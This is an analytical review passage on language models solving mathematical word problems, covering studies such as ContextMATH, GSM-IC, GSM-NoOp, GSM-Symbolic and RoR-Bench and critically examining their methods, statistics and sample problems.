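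Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, reversed the test by giving models the equations. They took 40 problems from GSM8K and 40 from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and presented each both in words and as equations. One ENEM problem concerns booklets of nine subway tickets. Two blue booklets and one red one cost 32.40 reais, and a blue ticket costs 5 cents more than two red ones. The problem asks for the price of a red booklet. In the mathematical version, the model has to find 9r from

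18b + 9r = 32.40 and b − r = r + 0.05.

Substituting b = 2r + 0.05 gives 45r = 31.5, so a red ticket costs 0.70 and a booklet 6.30.

The 35 models had at most 14 billion parameters and wrote chains of thought. On average they solved 52.0 percent of the GSM8K problems when these were stated in words and 70.5 percent when they were given as equations. For ENEM the figures were 26.6 and 54.5 percent. Supplying the equations thus cut the average error rate by a little under two fifths on both benchmarks. The models still failed many problems when given the equations, so solving equations was a serious difficulty too. Calais and colleagues emphasise the text, and report in their abstract that accuracy falls by a factor of 2 to 7 when models have to read the problem. The averages fall by factors of only about 1.4 on GSM8K and 2 on ENEM.

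### Competition problems retold as stories

Cao and colleagues built their benchmark, ContextMATH, from MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. OpenAI's o1-mini rewrote the problems, and three experts reviewed the results. The AIME problems appear in two new forms:

- **Plain story** ("Scenario Grounding"): the text describes the same mathematics as a real-world situation and gives the same information directly.
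- **Story with hidden conditions** ("Complexity Scaling"): the solver must also work out some of the conditions from clues.

One original problem asks for the last three digits of the number of ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. In the plain story, a, b and c are the output values of three components in an energy system. None may exceed 729 (3⁶), and the sum of their cubes must be divisible by 2,187 (3⁷).

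In the version with hidden conditions, three drones each take a whole number of steps. The limit on the steps is a power of 3, and 250 steps are allowed but 2,000 are not. The only power of 3 between those numbers is 729, so that is the limit. The sum of the cubes must be a multiple of another power of 3. A total of 8,748 (4 × 3⁷) passes and 1,458 (2 × 3⁶) fails, so the power is 3⁷.

The researchers tested 61 models, 46 of them open. Here are five of the results for AIME 2025, in percent.

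| Model | Original | Plain story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |

GPT-5's scores correspond to 27, 24 and 20 correct answers out of 30. The proprietary models answered each problem only once, so small differences mean little. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on AIME 2024 with hidden conditions than with plain stories. But the overall fall is too consistent to be chance. It averaged 13 points for plain stories and 20 for hidden conditions across the 15 proprietary models. These models are now more than a year old, and the size of the fall may differ for current ones.

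A lower score on the plain stories could have causes other than misreading. The original problems were public, so some models may have seen them in training and partly remembered the answers. The stories with hidden conditions also require extra calculation. If a story says there are 300 pairs of indicator lights, the solver must solve n(n − 1)/2 = 300 to find that n = 25. A mistake there is a calculation error that produces a wrong formulation. The instructions for writing these stories also called for irrelevant details.

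### How far to trust the 80 percent

Cao and colleagues looked at stories that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B got wrong after solving the original version, and had GPT-5 label the errors as formulation, calculation, logic or other. About 80 percent of each model's failures contained a formulation error.

This figure is a share of the new failures, not of all errors. The researchers kept only problems whose original version the model had solved, which excluded most of those whose mathematics was too hard for it. That is reasonable for studying what the stories changed, but it also makes calculation errors rarer in the sample, so the figure isn't comparable with the shares in the hand counts.

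The quality of the stories is a more serious concern, because the published examples contain faults. In the original triples problem, a, b and c may equal 729, but the drones' steps must remain *below* that limit. The original condition allows 885,735 triples, and the answer is the last three digits, 735. Excluding every triple that contains 729 removes 12,313 of them and leaves 873,422, so a model that read "below" correctly would answer 422 and get no credit.

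The story's wording is also partly responsible for DeepSeek-R1's error in another published example. The original problem has two rectangles, 107 by 16 and 184 by 17, each with a long side on the same straight line. The story turns them into platforms called the Alpha Pad and the Echo Deck and gives each a length and a width. The Alpha Pad's side on the line is 107 metres and joins a back corner to a front corner, so its length runs from front to back. The Echo Deck's side on the line joins its two *front* corners. If its length also runs from front to back, that side is its width, 17 metres. DeepSeek-R1 read it that way, and GPT-5 labelled this an incorrect interpretation because the side is 184 in the original. The reading seems natural, but with 17 metres on the line, the corners cannot come in the order in which the story lists them.

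In a third example, the time a gear takes to rotate once is adjustable but "must not exceed six rotations per minute". At six rotations per minute, each rotation takes 10 seconds, so if x is the time in seconds, the intended condition is x ≥ 10. DeepSeek-R1 failed to find this condition. The intention is fairly clear, but the sentence compares a time with a speed, so a solver has to correct the wording first.

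Most of the stories must be sound, since GPT-5 gave the expected answer to 24 of the 30 plain AIME 2025 stories. But even a few faulty stories could explain much of the drop, which for GPT-5 was only three problems on the plain stories and seven on those with hidden conditions. Some of the failures in the 80 percent are probably cases where a model correctly read a story that does not match the original problem.

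### Is a correct formulation a prerequisite?

Cao and colleagues also measured formulation directly. They asked models to write only the mathematical problem behind each story, then used o1-mini to judge whether it was equivalent to the original. These judgements matched human ones in over 90 percent of cases for two Qwen3 models. The researchers report three figures, where F means that the formulation is correct and R means that the model's answer to the story is correct.

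- **Formulation accuracy**, P(F), is the share of stories that the model formulates correctly.
- **Necessity**, P(F | R), is the share of correctly answered stories that the model also formulates correctly.
- **Sufficiency**, P(R | F), is the share of correctly formulated stories that the model also answers correctly.

GPT-5's formulation accuracy was 90.5 percent on MATH-500, 85.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 73.3 percent on AIME 2025. Smaller models scored lower, and their scores also generally fell as the mathematics became harder. Necessity was usually higher than formulation accuracy, which led the researchers to conclude that correct formulation is a prerequisite for success.

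If that were strictly true, a model would never answer correctly after a wrong formulation. The paper does not report how often this happened, but its figures are enough to calculate it. For GPT-5 on AIME 2025, with both kinds of story combined, formulation accuracy is 73.3 percent and necessity and sufficiency are both 79.2 percent. So

P(R) = P(F) × P(R | F) / P(F | R) = 0.733 × 0.792 / 0.792 = 0.733.

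Of these correct answers, 20.8 percent go with a wrong formulation:

P(R and not F) = 0.733 × 0.208 ≈ 0.152.

Since 26.7 percent of formulations are wrong,

P(R | not F) = 0.152 / 0.267 ≈ 0.57.

GPT-5 answered correctly about 57 percent of the time when the judge rejected its formulation. The results for each of the two kinds of story fit whole numbers out of 30, which gives these counts.

| Formulation | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
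|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 35 | 9 | 44 |
| Judged wrong | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The exact rate is therefore 9 out of 16, or 56 percent (the 57 percent figure comes from averaging percentages). The same calculation for AIME 2024 gives 6 out of 9. Over both years, GPT-5 answered 82 percent of the stories correctly when its formulation was judged correct and 60 percent when it was judged wrong. Correct formulation and correct answers are related, but much more weakly than "prerequisite" suggests.

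The main reason may be that F and R come from separate runs. GPT-5 wrote the formulation in one reply and solved the story in another, so it could have misread the story in only one of them. Suppose a model reads each story correctly three times out of four and never answers correctly after misreading it. Correct reading is then a prerequisite for a correct answer within each run. But a quarter of its correct answers would still be paired with a wrong formulation from the other run, so necessity would be 75 percent, the same as formulation accuracy. A figure of 79.2 percent therefore neither establishes nor refutes the claim.

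Errors by the judge could also explain some of the nine cases. Faulty stories would instead make formulation and answer seem more closely linked than they are. For example, a model that read the drone story literally would write a formulation with the strict limit and answer 422, and both would be marked wrong.

Testing the formulation and the answer in separate runs also affects sufficiency. GPT-5 solved 35 of the 44 stories it had formulated correctly, or 80 percent, compared with 90 percent of the original problems. Cao and colleagues treat the remaining failures as evidence of a second bottleneck, in reasoning, but the model may have misread some of those stories only in the run that produced the answer. A better test would take the formulation from the same solution as the answer, as the definition of a pure misreading requires.

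### Adding a formulation stage, or training on stories

Giving formulation to a separate model did not help in experiments by Cao and colleagues. One model turned the story into a mathematical problem, and another solved that problem without seeing the story. With Qwen3-14B in both roles, the average score was 56.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent when it solved the stories directly. Training the formulation model on pairs of stories and original problems lowered the score to 24.6 percent. With Qwen3-8B, the score was 53.9 percent when it solved the stories directly, 48.9 percent with an untrained formulation model and 20.8 percent with a trained one.

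In this arrangement the solver needs a usable formulation because it has nothing else to work from. The small loss for the untrained 14B pair suggests that its formulations kept nearly everything the solver needed. But separating the steps brought no benefit, and the solver could no longer go back to the story when something in the mathematics looked wrong.

The collapse after training is harder to explain. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that models don't easily learn formulation from such pairs. Another possibility is that the pairs taught the model to write the problem without working anything out first, which would especially hurt its handling of hidden conditions. The paper does not test this.

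Training models to solve the stories themselves worked better. The researchers gave versions of Qwen3 that had no such training 50,000 original problems, 50,000 stories, or both, for the same number of steps. These are the results for the 14B model on AIME 2024, in percent.

| Training | Original | Plain story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Originals | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 |
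| Stories | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |

Training on stories gave higher scores on stories than training on the original problems did. It also raised the score on the originals by 8 points, so the model had not improved only at reading stories. The gap between originals and plain stories was 11 points after training on originals and 12 after training on stories. Only training on both narrowed it, to 4 points. On AIME 2025, the gap was still 13 points after training on both.

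Another weakness of the comparison is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to the original problems, while Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions to the stories. This difference could explain some of the stories' advantage, particularly since Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the models being trained.

### Writing conditions for a program to solve

Scheduling problems allow a cleaner separation, because a program can do all the calculation. Suppose two people need the earliest one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00, and one is busy until 10:00. If s is the starting hour, the conditions are s ≥ 9, s + 1 ≤ 17 and s ≥ 10. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions, will return 10:00. If a model writes the last condition as s ≥ 9, the solver will return 9:00. The solver's calculation is still correct, so the error comes from the model's formulation.

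*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with asking models for the solution directly. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 problems each in calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. The models wrote either ordinary Python programs, which also had to carry out the search, or conditions for the Z3 solver. Direct answers were better in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and task.

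The researchers examined 80 examples by hand, half from Qwen3-32B and half from GPT-5, and sorted the errors of meaning into three classes: missing constraints, wrongly defined constraints, and faults in defining or calling the solver. Wrongly defined constraints, which this report calls misread relations and wrong values, made up most of the errors overall and 95 percent of Qwen3's. In one case, the program treated a start time as an end time. Missing constraints, which this report calls dropped conditions, were much rarer.

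Feedback from the solver did little to fix these errors. The models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan, and this removed most of the crashes and most of the failures to find a plan. But a program with a wrong time in it may run without crashing and return a plan, so the model gets no prompt to revise it. Failures were also more common on problems with more constraints. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the Python method's success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half its rate on the fifth with the fewest.

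Models did not always formulate a problem when asked to. Amonkar and colleagues labelled 160 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Writing code was the main focus in fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's. In the others, the models tried to solve the problem themselves. Sometimes they then wrote a program that contained their answer but none of the problem's conditions. Such a program can return a correct plan without containing any formulation to grade, so researchers who measure formulation by running the code also have to inspect it.

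### Reconciling the results

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and those of Cheng and colleagues to the difficulty of the text. In their account, formulation is manageable in GSM8K but becomes the bottleneck in complex stories. This is probably part of the explanation, but whether the model can write out its working seems at least as important. Cheng and colleagues' main test required an immediate answer, which makes long calculations very hard. Chung and Toshniwal used a similar Llama model on the same benchmark but let it write each step. Wrong equations were then the main source of error, although the text was no harder.

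The two studies also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared formulation with calculation across all problems. Cao and colleagues explained failures only on problems whose original version the model had already solved, which makes formulation more likely to be identified as the cause. They also tested stronger models, many of them trained to reason at length, which were less likely to fail at calculation.

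Both findings could therefore be correct. A small model that must answer immediately mostly fails at calculation, even when it can formulate the problem. A stronger model that can write out its reasoning mostly calculates well, and a larger share of its remaining errors comes from the formulation, especially when the text is long or gives its conditions indirectly. Neither study tested the same models on the same stories with and without a chain of thought, which would show how much of the difference comes from the written reasoning and how much from the text.

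## Adding or rewording text in grade-school problems

A paired test compares a model's answers to two versions of a problem that differ in one controlled respect. In the tests below, researchers add or reword text without changing how to solve the problem. If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, the edit caused the change, but showing that the model misread something requires further evidence.

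Let b be the share of problems that the model solves only in the original version, and c the share it solves only in the edited version. The edit changes accuracy by c − b. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, the model may have lost 5 percent of the problems and gained none, or lost 12 percent and gained 7. In the second case, the answers are unstable in general, and almost any edit would change some of them. A good paired test therefore reports both b and c.

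### What has to stay the same

In the lollipop problem, renaming Jean or adding that her brother owns 5 marbles doesn't change the calculation. Starting her with 3,046 lollipops instead of 30 keeps the same formulation but makes the arithmetic harder, so a model could lose accuracy without misreading the problem more often.

Extra text makes a problem longer, so a fair comparison needs a version with harmless text of the same length. Rewording can also change the number of steps or the form of the answer. These have to match too, because an additional step, or an answer in cents instead of dollars, could lower the score on its own. The stories that Cao and colleagues made from competition problems changed several of these at once.

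GSM8K is public, so a model may memorize an original question in training and do worse on a new version for that reason alone. Comparing two new versions avoids this. Choosing problems that a model has already solved also biases the results, because some of those solutions were lucky and the model will do worse on almost any rewording.

### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 GSM8K problems and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each. They wrote these sentences from templates, varying the topic, the person mentioned and the size of the number. Their benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, of which they used 4,000.

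They tested two early OpenAI models, Codex and a version of GPT-3.5. With a chain of thought, Codex's accuracy fell from 95.0 percent on the original problems to 72.4 percent on the altered ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 80.0 to 68.4 percent. When Codex wrote a program instead, its accuracy fell from 83.0 to 54.4 percent. Both models are now obsolete, but their solutions show how varied the resulting errors can be.

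In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts her 2 months. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. How much will Maria spend on soap in a year? The answer is 8 × 12 / 2 = $48. Three ways of prompting gave three different wrong answers:

- With an ordinary chain of thought, the model calculated 8 × 12 = $96. It had repeated that a bar lasts 2 months but never used the fact, so this is a dropped condition.
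- With a prompt that first splits the problem into smaller questions, the model had Maria buy a bar every 10 months, then answered $960. It gave her the neighbour's interval, which is a misread relation. But a bar every 10 months would cost only $9.60 a year, so the solution also contains a reasoning error.
- The program bought 2 bars a month instead of one every 2 months, and returned $192. This is a misread relation too.

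Only the $960 solution uses the number from the irrelevant sentence, so searching the solutions for that number would miss the other two misreadings.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which gave the original versions an advantage. With a chain of thought, Codex scored 95.0 percent on these originals but only 60.3 percent on a wider set of GSM8K problems. GSM-IC also has no neutral sentence for comparison. The closest is a sentence on an unrelated topic, such as somebody's shoe size. Codex scored 80.7 percent with off-topic sentences and 63.1 percent with on-topic ones. The selection of problems cannot explain this difference of about 18 points, because both kinds of sentence were added to essentially the same problems.

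Shi and colleagues also report that Codex solved every version they tried for only 6 percent of the base problems. This measure is much stricter than the one that gave 72.4 percent. Each base problem had about 40 versions in the sample, so a model that failed each version independently 5 percent of the time would get all 40 right for only about 13 percent of the problems (0.95⁴⁰).

### Statements that seem relevant

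In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added statements that are harder to dismiss because they look relevant, though they do not affect the answer.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. That would be correct if small kiwis did not count, so both solutions are pure misreadings with an invented condition.

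The table gives some of the scores, in percent. The "plain" problems have new names and numbers but no added statement.

| Model | Plain | With the statement | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

These drops are too large to be chance. The exact figures for small open models need some caution, because the paper gives identical scores to several models and their instruction-tuned versions. For example, it lists the same pair of scores, 74.6 and 18.6 percent, for both versions of Llama 3 8B, although their scores on GSM8K itself differed, at 55.8 and 76.0 percent.

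All the models in the table are from 2024, so the scores do not show how often current reasoning models make this mistake. Among these models, accuracy on the plain problems does not reliably predict the size of the drop. GPT-4o and o1-preview did about equally well on the plain problems, but GPT-4o lost twice as many points.

Two of o1-preview's errors show that an irrelevant statement can affect more than how a model reads the conditions. In one, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the problem asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The model subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year, so it misread the question.

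The other error is more debatable. In this problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the task is to find how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The expected answer is $60, but both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. The donation doesn't change what the loaves cost, but the word "if" ties it to the question, so a careful reader might think it is meant to matter. If many of the added statements are like this, some of the drop comes from faulty problems.

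Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the added statement. Llama 3 8B did no better than before. The prompt contained the method eight times, so a missing method is unlikely to explain the model's errors.

### Length, numbers and meaning

GSM-NoOp makes a problem longer, usually adds a number, and adds a fact that seems to matter. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, separated the effects of these three changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes built a new version. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed statements for each template, and a person picked one that was plausible but did not affect the answer.

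They also wrote two kinds of filler of the same length. One kind contains the same number as the misleading statement but makes it irrelevant to the calculation. In the kiwi problem, it might mention that the orchard is on Route 5. The other kind contains no number. The differences between the scores, in percentage points, show how much each feature contributes.

| Model | Extra text | Adding a number | Making it seem relevant | Total drop |
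|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

Length has little effect at this scale, and at least two thirds of each drop comes from what the statement appears to mean. The last comparison is much better evidence about reading than the original drop, because it holds both length and numbers fixed.

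The size of the drop also depends heavily on which statements are added. Gemma 2 9B lost 30 points here, compared with 57 on the original GSM-NoOp. The two studies also used different prompts, so the statements may not account for the whole difference.

### Whether the failure is in reading or planning

Qu and Gomes conclude that the misleading statement disrupts planning rather than reading. They divide the model's processing into four stages: stripping away the story's details, planning the operations, inserting the numbers and calculating.

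Qu and Gomes looked for the stage that fails using activation patching, which Cheng and colleagues had used to locate where the model chooses an operation. They took problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved when a filler was added but not when the misleading statement was added. They copied the model's internal states for the text of the filler version into its run on the misleading version, one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer up to the 22nd of 80 made the correct answer as likely as in the filler version, but by layer 36 it had little effect. The failure therefore arises between those layers, which Qu and Gomes identify with planning.

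They make that identification by comparing problems that differ by one necessary operation. But a problem that needs another operation also states another condition, so the comparison cannot fully separate understanding a condition from planning how to use it. Layers 22 to 36 could be where the model interprets the problem as excluding small kiwis, or where it selects the step of subtracting 5.

A second experiment has a similar difficulty. Qu and Gomes switched off 297 attention heads (components that move information between words) in Llama's planning layers. The model then solved 2 percent of the plain problems it had solved before, compared with 98 percent when they switched off the same number of heads elsewhere. Two people read 60 of the resulting wrong solutions and agreed that 91 percent were planning failures, in which the model read the problem correctly but used wrong operations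 or left some out.

In one problem, fog moves across a city 42 miles wide, advancing 3 miles every 398 minutes, so it needs 14 × 398 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With the heads switched off, Llama answered 398. Qu and Gomes treat this as a planning failure, but Llama may instead have misread the question as asking how long the fog takes to cover 3 miles. As with Kelian's recipes, a missing step and a misread question can produce the same solution.

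A solution that subtracts five kiwis is a misreading under the definition used here because it relies on a condition that the problem does not contain, whether the model added that condition while reading or while planning. The stage does matter for fixing the error, since a prompt that makes the model restate the facts might not help if the model goes wrong afterwards.

Irrelevant text can also cause errors other than misreadings. For *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial problems with controlled distractions. They found that the distractions affected both which steps models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic.

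### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues also compared scores on the 100 original questions with scores on their 50 new versions that had no added statement. Gemma 2 9B scored 87.0 percent on the originals and 79.1 percent on the new versions, while GPT-4o barely changed, scoring 95.0 and 94.9 percent. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was at the high end of the scores on the new sets. The researchers took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data and do not truly reason.

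The score on the original questions is uncertain, however, because there are only 100 of them. For a score of 87 out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 92 percent, which just includes Gemma's score on the new versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that a fair test must allow for the uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant if both scores are treated as uncertain, but reply that a true reasoner who can solve a question would solve every renamed version, so there should be almost no variation to allow for. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova add in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the usual formula makes error bars too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

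The agreement among 21 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If the originals happen to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model will tend to do worse on the new ones.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the comparison on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for differences between questions. Fifty versions of one question are not 50 independent tests, because a model that finds one version hard will probably find the others hard too. Their mixed-effects model therefore estimates how difficult each question is and, separately, how much it matters whether the question is an original or a new version:

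log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uⱼ + b × v.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the general level of accuracy, and uⱼ adjusts for the difficulty of question j. The variable v is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of the new version. (This b is unrelated to the share of lost problems above.) If new versions halve the odds of a correct answer, a model that solves a question 90 percent of the time would solve the new version about 82 percent of the time, because the odds fall from 9 to 4.5.

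To test whether b could be zero, the researchers resampled the 100 questions 2,000 times, keeping each question together with all its versions, and estimated b again each time. They counted the effect as significant if nearly all the estimates had the same sign. It was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, including Gemma 2 9B. This count is not corrected for testing 20 models at once, which favors the original claim.

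The new versions also contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. The share of numbers below a certain value differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. Długosz and colleagues therefore gave each question a score, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, and added it to their statistical model. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 scores about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. After this correction, the effect of the new version was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 language models.

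Those 4 models, or the 12 others, may still be affected, because a test based on 100 questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. But the comparison gives little support to general claims about reasoning, and even less to claims about reading.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to rule out arithmetic errors as the cause of the drop by checking the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote down. The model got 98.9 percent of them right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. Small differences add up over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7 to 93.4 percent. That would explain only about 2 of the 8 points Gemma lost.

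Długosz and colleagues also looked for causes by changing the form of the worked examples in the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it wrote prose, but not when it wrote a program to do the calculation, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. For the small Gemma 2B, the effect disappeared when the examples listed the given facts and the goal before solving. The researchers suggest that Gemma had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. That would be a form of misreading, but they did not confirm it because they looked only at final answers, not at the solutions.

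They did not re-test the irrelevant statements of GSM-NoOp. Their criticism therefore leaves those much larger drops untouched.

### Simpler sentences

Another possibility is that models fail on problems whose sentences are hard to parse. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested this with five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the complexity of each problem as

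I / D + S / n + D.

D is the number of content words (nouns, names, numbers and verbs). I is the count of content words between each word and the word it depends on grammatically. S is the largest number of grammatical expectations left open at any point, such as the verb expected after a subject, and n is the number of words in the problem.

Failed GSM8K problems scored 2.8 to 5.2 points higher than solved ones, depending on the model. The researchers call the measure independent of length, but its last term is a word count. In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", D is 5, while the one word between "brushes" and "horses" adds only 0.2. The failed problems may have scored higher only because they contained a few more facts and so needed more steps.

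For each failed problem, the researchers then found a solved problem with a similar grammatical structure and had Llama 3 8B reword the failed one to match that structure. With the new wording, scores on GSM8K rose from 84.5 to 88.9 percent for Qwen 7B, the best model, and from 24.0 to 35.7 percent for Granite 7B, the worst.

These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers reworded only the failed problems. Suppose a model solves 750 of 1,000 problems, and rewording all 1,000 would turn 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. Accuracy would stay at 75 percent, but a researcher who reworded only the 250 failures would report a rise to 80 percent.

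After the rewording, the five models solved 13 to 32 percent of the GSM8K problems they had failed. Some of that would probably have happened with any change. When Qu and Gomes doubled the output of randomly chosen attention heads in Llama 3.3, the model corrected 19 percent of its wrong answers to problems with a misleading statement. This shows that wrong answers can be quite unstable, though 19 percent is not a baseline for the rewording experiment because the models and problems differ. A better test would also reword the problems the models had solved, and compare simpler wording with different but equally complex wording.

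Rewording can also change what a problem means. In one example, Will invites 9 friends to a party, 4 can't come, and he wants enough cupcakes "so each person could have exactly 8". That could mean 40 cupcakes for the five guests, or 48 if Will eats too. In the reworded version, he wants "to give each person 8 cupcakes", which makes 40 the more natural answer. An annotator judged the two versions to have the same meaning. If the gain came from removing an ambiguity, it is not evidence that the model had trouble with grammar.

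### When "more than" calls for subtraction

The cleanest pairs come from Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* Alice has 5 apples, and the problem asks how many Bob has. The text then gives one of two facts:

- Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice.
- Alice has 3 more apples than Bob.

Both mean that Bob has 5 − 3 = 2 apples. The numbers, the answer and the length are the same, but "fewer" suggests subtraction and "more" suggests addition. Children find the version with "more" harder. One explanation is that they have to turn the statement round before using it, and sometimes do so incorrectly.

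The researchers generated new problems of this kind, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and almost all of these older models did significantly worse when the wording suggested the wrong operation. Having the models write a chain of thought strengthened most of the effects.

The researchers came across similar evidence while constructing the problems. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo correct the grammar of their sentences and told it to change as little as possible, but it sometimes replaced a statement containing the misleading word with an equivalent one containing the helpful word. They had to filter these out.

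They also compared different situations that need the same calculation. If Alice has 5 apples and gives Bob 3, she has 5 − 3 left. Children find this easier than a problem comparing how many apples Alice and Bob have, and so did almost all the models. Children also find subtraction harder when they have to borrow from the tens, as in 22 − 3. The researchers did not find this effect in the models, so the models resembled children in how they handled the text but not in how they calculated.

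This is good evidence that relational wording affects models, and it fits LaMDA's error on the coin problem, where "30 more than" became "30". But the evidence does not show how the models went wrong. A model that reads "Alice has 3 more" as "Bob has 3 more" should answer 8. If most of the wrong answers were 8, that would support the explanation that models misread the relation, while scattered answers would suggest some other difficulty.

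### From a drop in accuracy to a misreading

A drop in accuracy in a well-controlled paired test shows that the model's answers are sensitive to the text. To find out whether the model misread the text, researchers have to look at the problems it solved in one version but failed in the other, and infer from each failed solution which conditions it used and which question it answered.

Predicting the wrong answer that a misreading would produce makes the misreading easier to identify. In the kiwi problem, leaving out the small kiwis gives 185, a number that an arithmetic slip is unlikely to produce. Misreadings that don't lead to such a recognizable answer, like forgetting the 2 months in the soap problem, require a closer look at the steps.

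Qu and Gomes' data allow a rough version of this check. Llama 3.3 gave wrong answers to 22 percent of the 5,000 problems containing a misleading statement, or about 1,100. It failed only 5 percent of the plain problems, a rate that would give about 250 failures in 5,000, so about 850 of the failures are extra. In at least 720 of the wrong solutions, the chain of thought contains a number that appears only in the misleading statement. One would expect this if the model used the statement in most of the extra failures. But a solution can mention a number and then ignore it, so the count alone does not show how many of the 720 are misreadings.

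## Changing or removing a condition so that the familiar answer is wrong

Researchers can change a condition that a problem's answer depends on and keep nearly everything else the same. This changes the correct answer, whereas adding an irrelevant sentence or rewording the problem does not. A model that overlooks the changed condition will answer the original problem, so researchers know in advance which wrong answer to look for.

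Suppose the answer to the original problem is A and the answer to the altered one is B. A model that answers B has probably taken the change into account. If it answers A, it has probably solved the original problem, which makes the error a pure misreading. Any other answer suggests a different mistake. The model has to be tested on both versions, because if it can't solve the original, it may fail the altered one for the same reason. The test works best with well-known problems, whose usual answers a model is likely to have learned in training.

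### Two cars that never meet

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built a Chinese benchmark called RoR-Bench, which includes 158 pairs of text problems. Most are at primary-school level. Seventeen people collected familiar puzzles and altered each one so that it needed a different method, changing as few words as possible. One pair goes like this:

- **Original:** Two cars set off at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. After how many hours do they meet?
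- **Altered:** The cars, cities and speeds are the same, but the cars drive away from each other. After how many hours do they meet?

The cars in the original problem meet after 300 / (60 + 70), or about 2.3 hours, but in the altered version they never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong both in Chinese and in the researchers' English translation. The translation is not quite a fair test, because cars driving towards each other also travel in "opposite directions". The Chinese phrase doesn't have this ambiguity.

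Across the whole set, o1 scored 86 percent on the originals and 30 percent on the altered problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86 to 23 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 77 to 27 percent. The average drop was 52 points. The researchers chose originals that leading models could already solve, which explains some of the drop but can't explain most of it.

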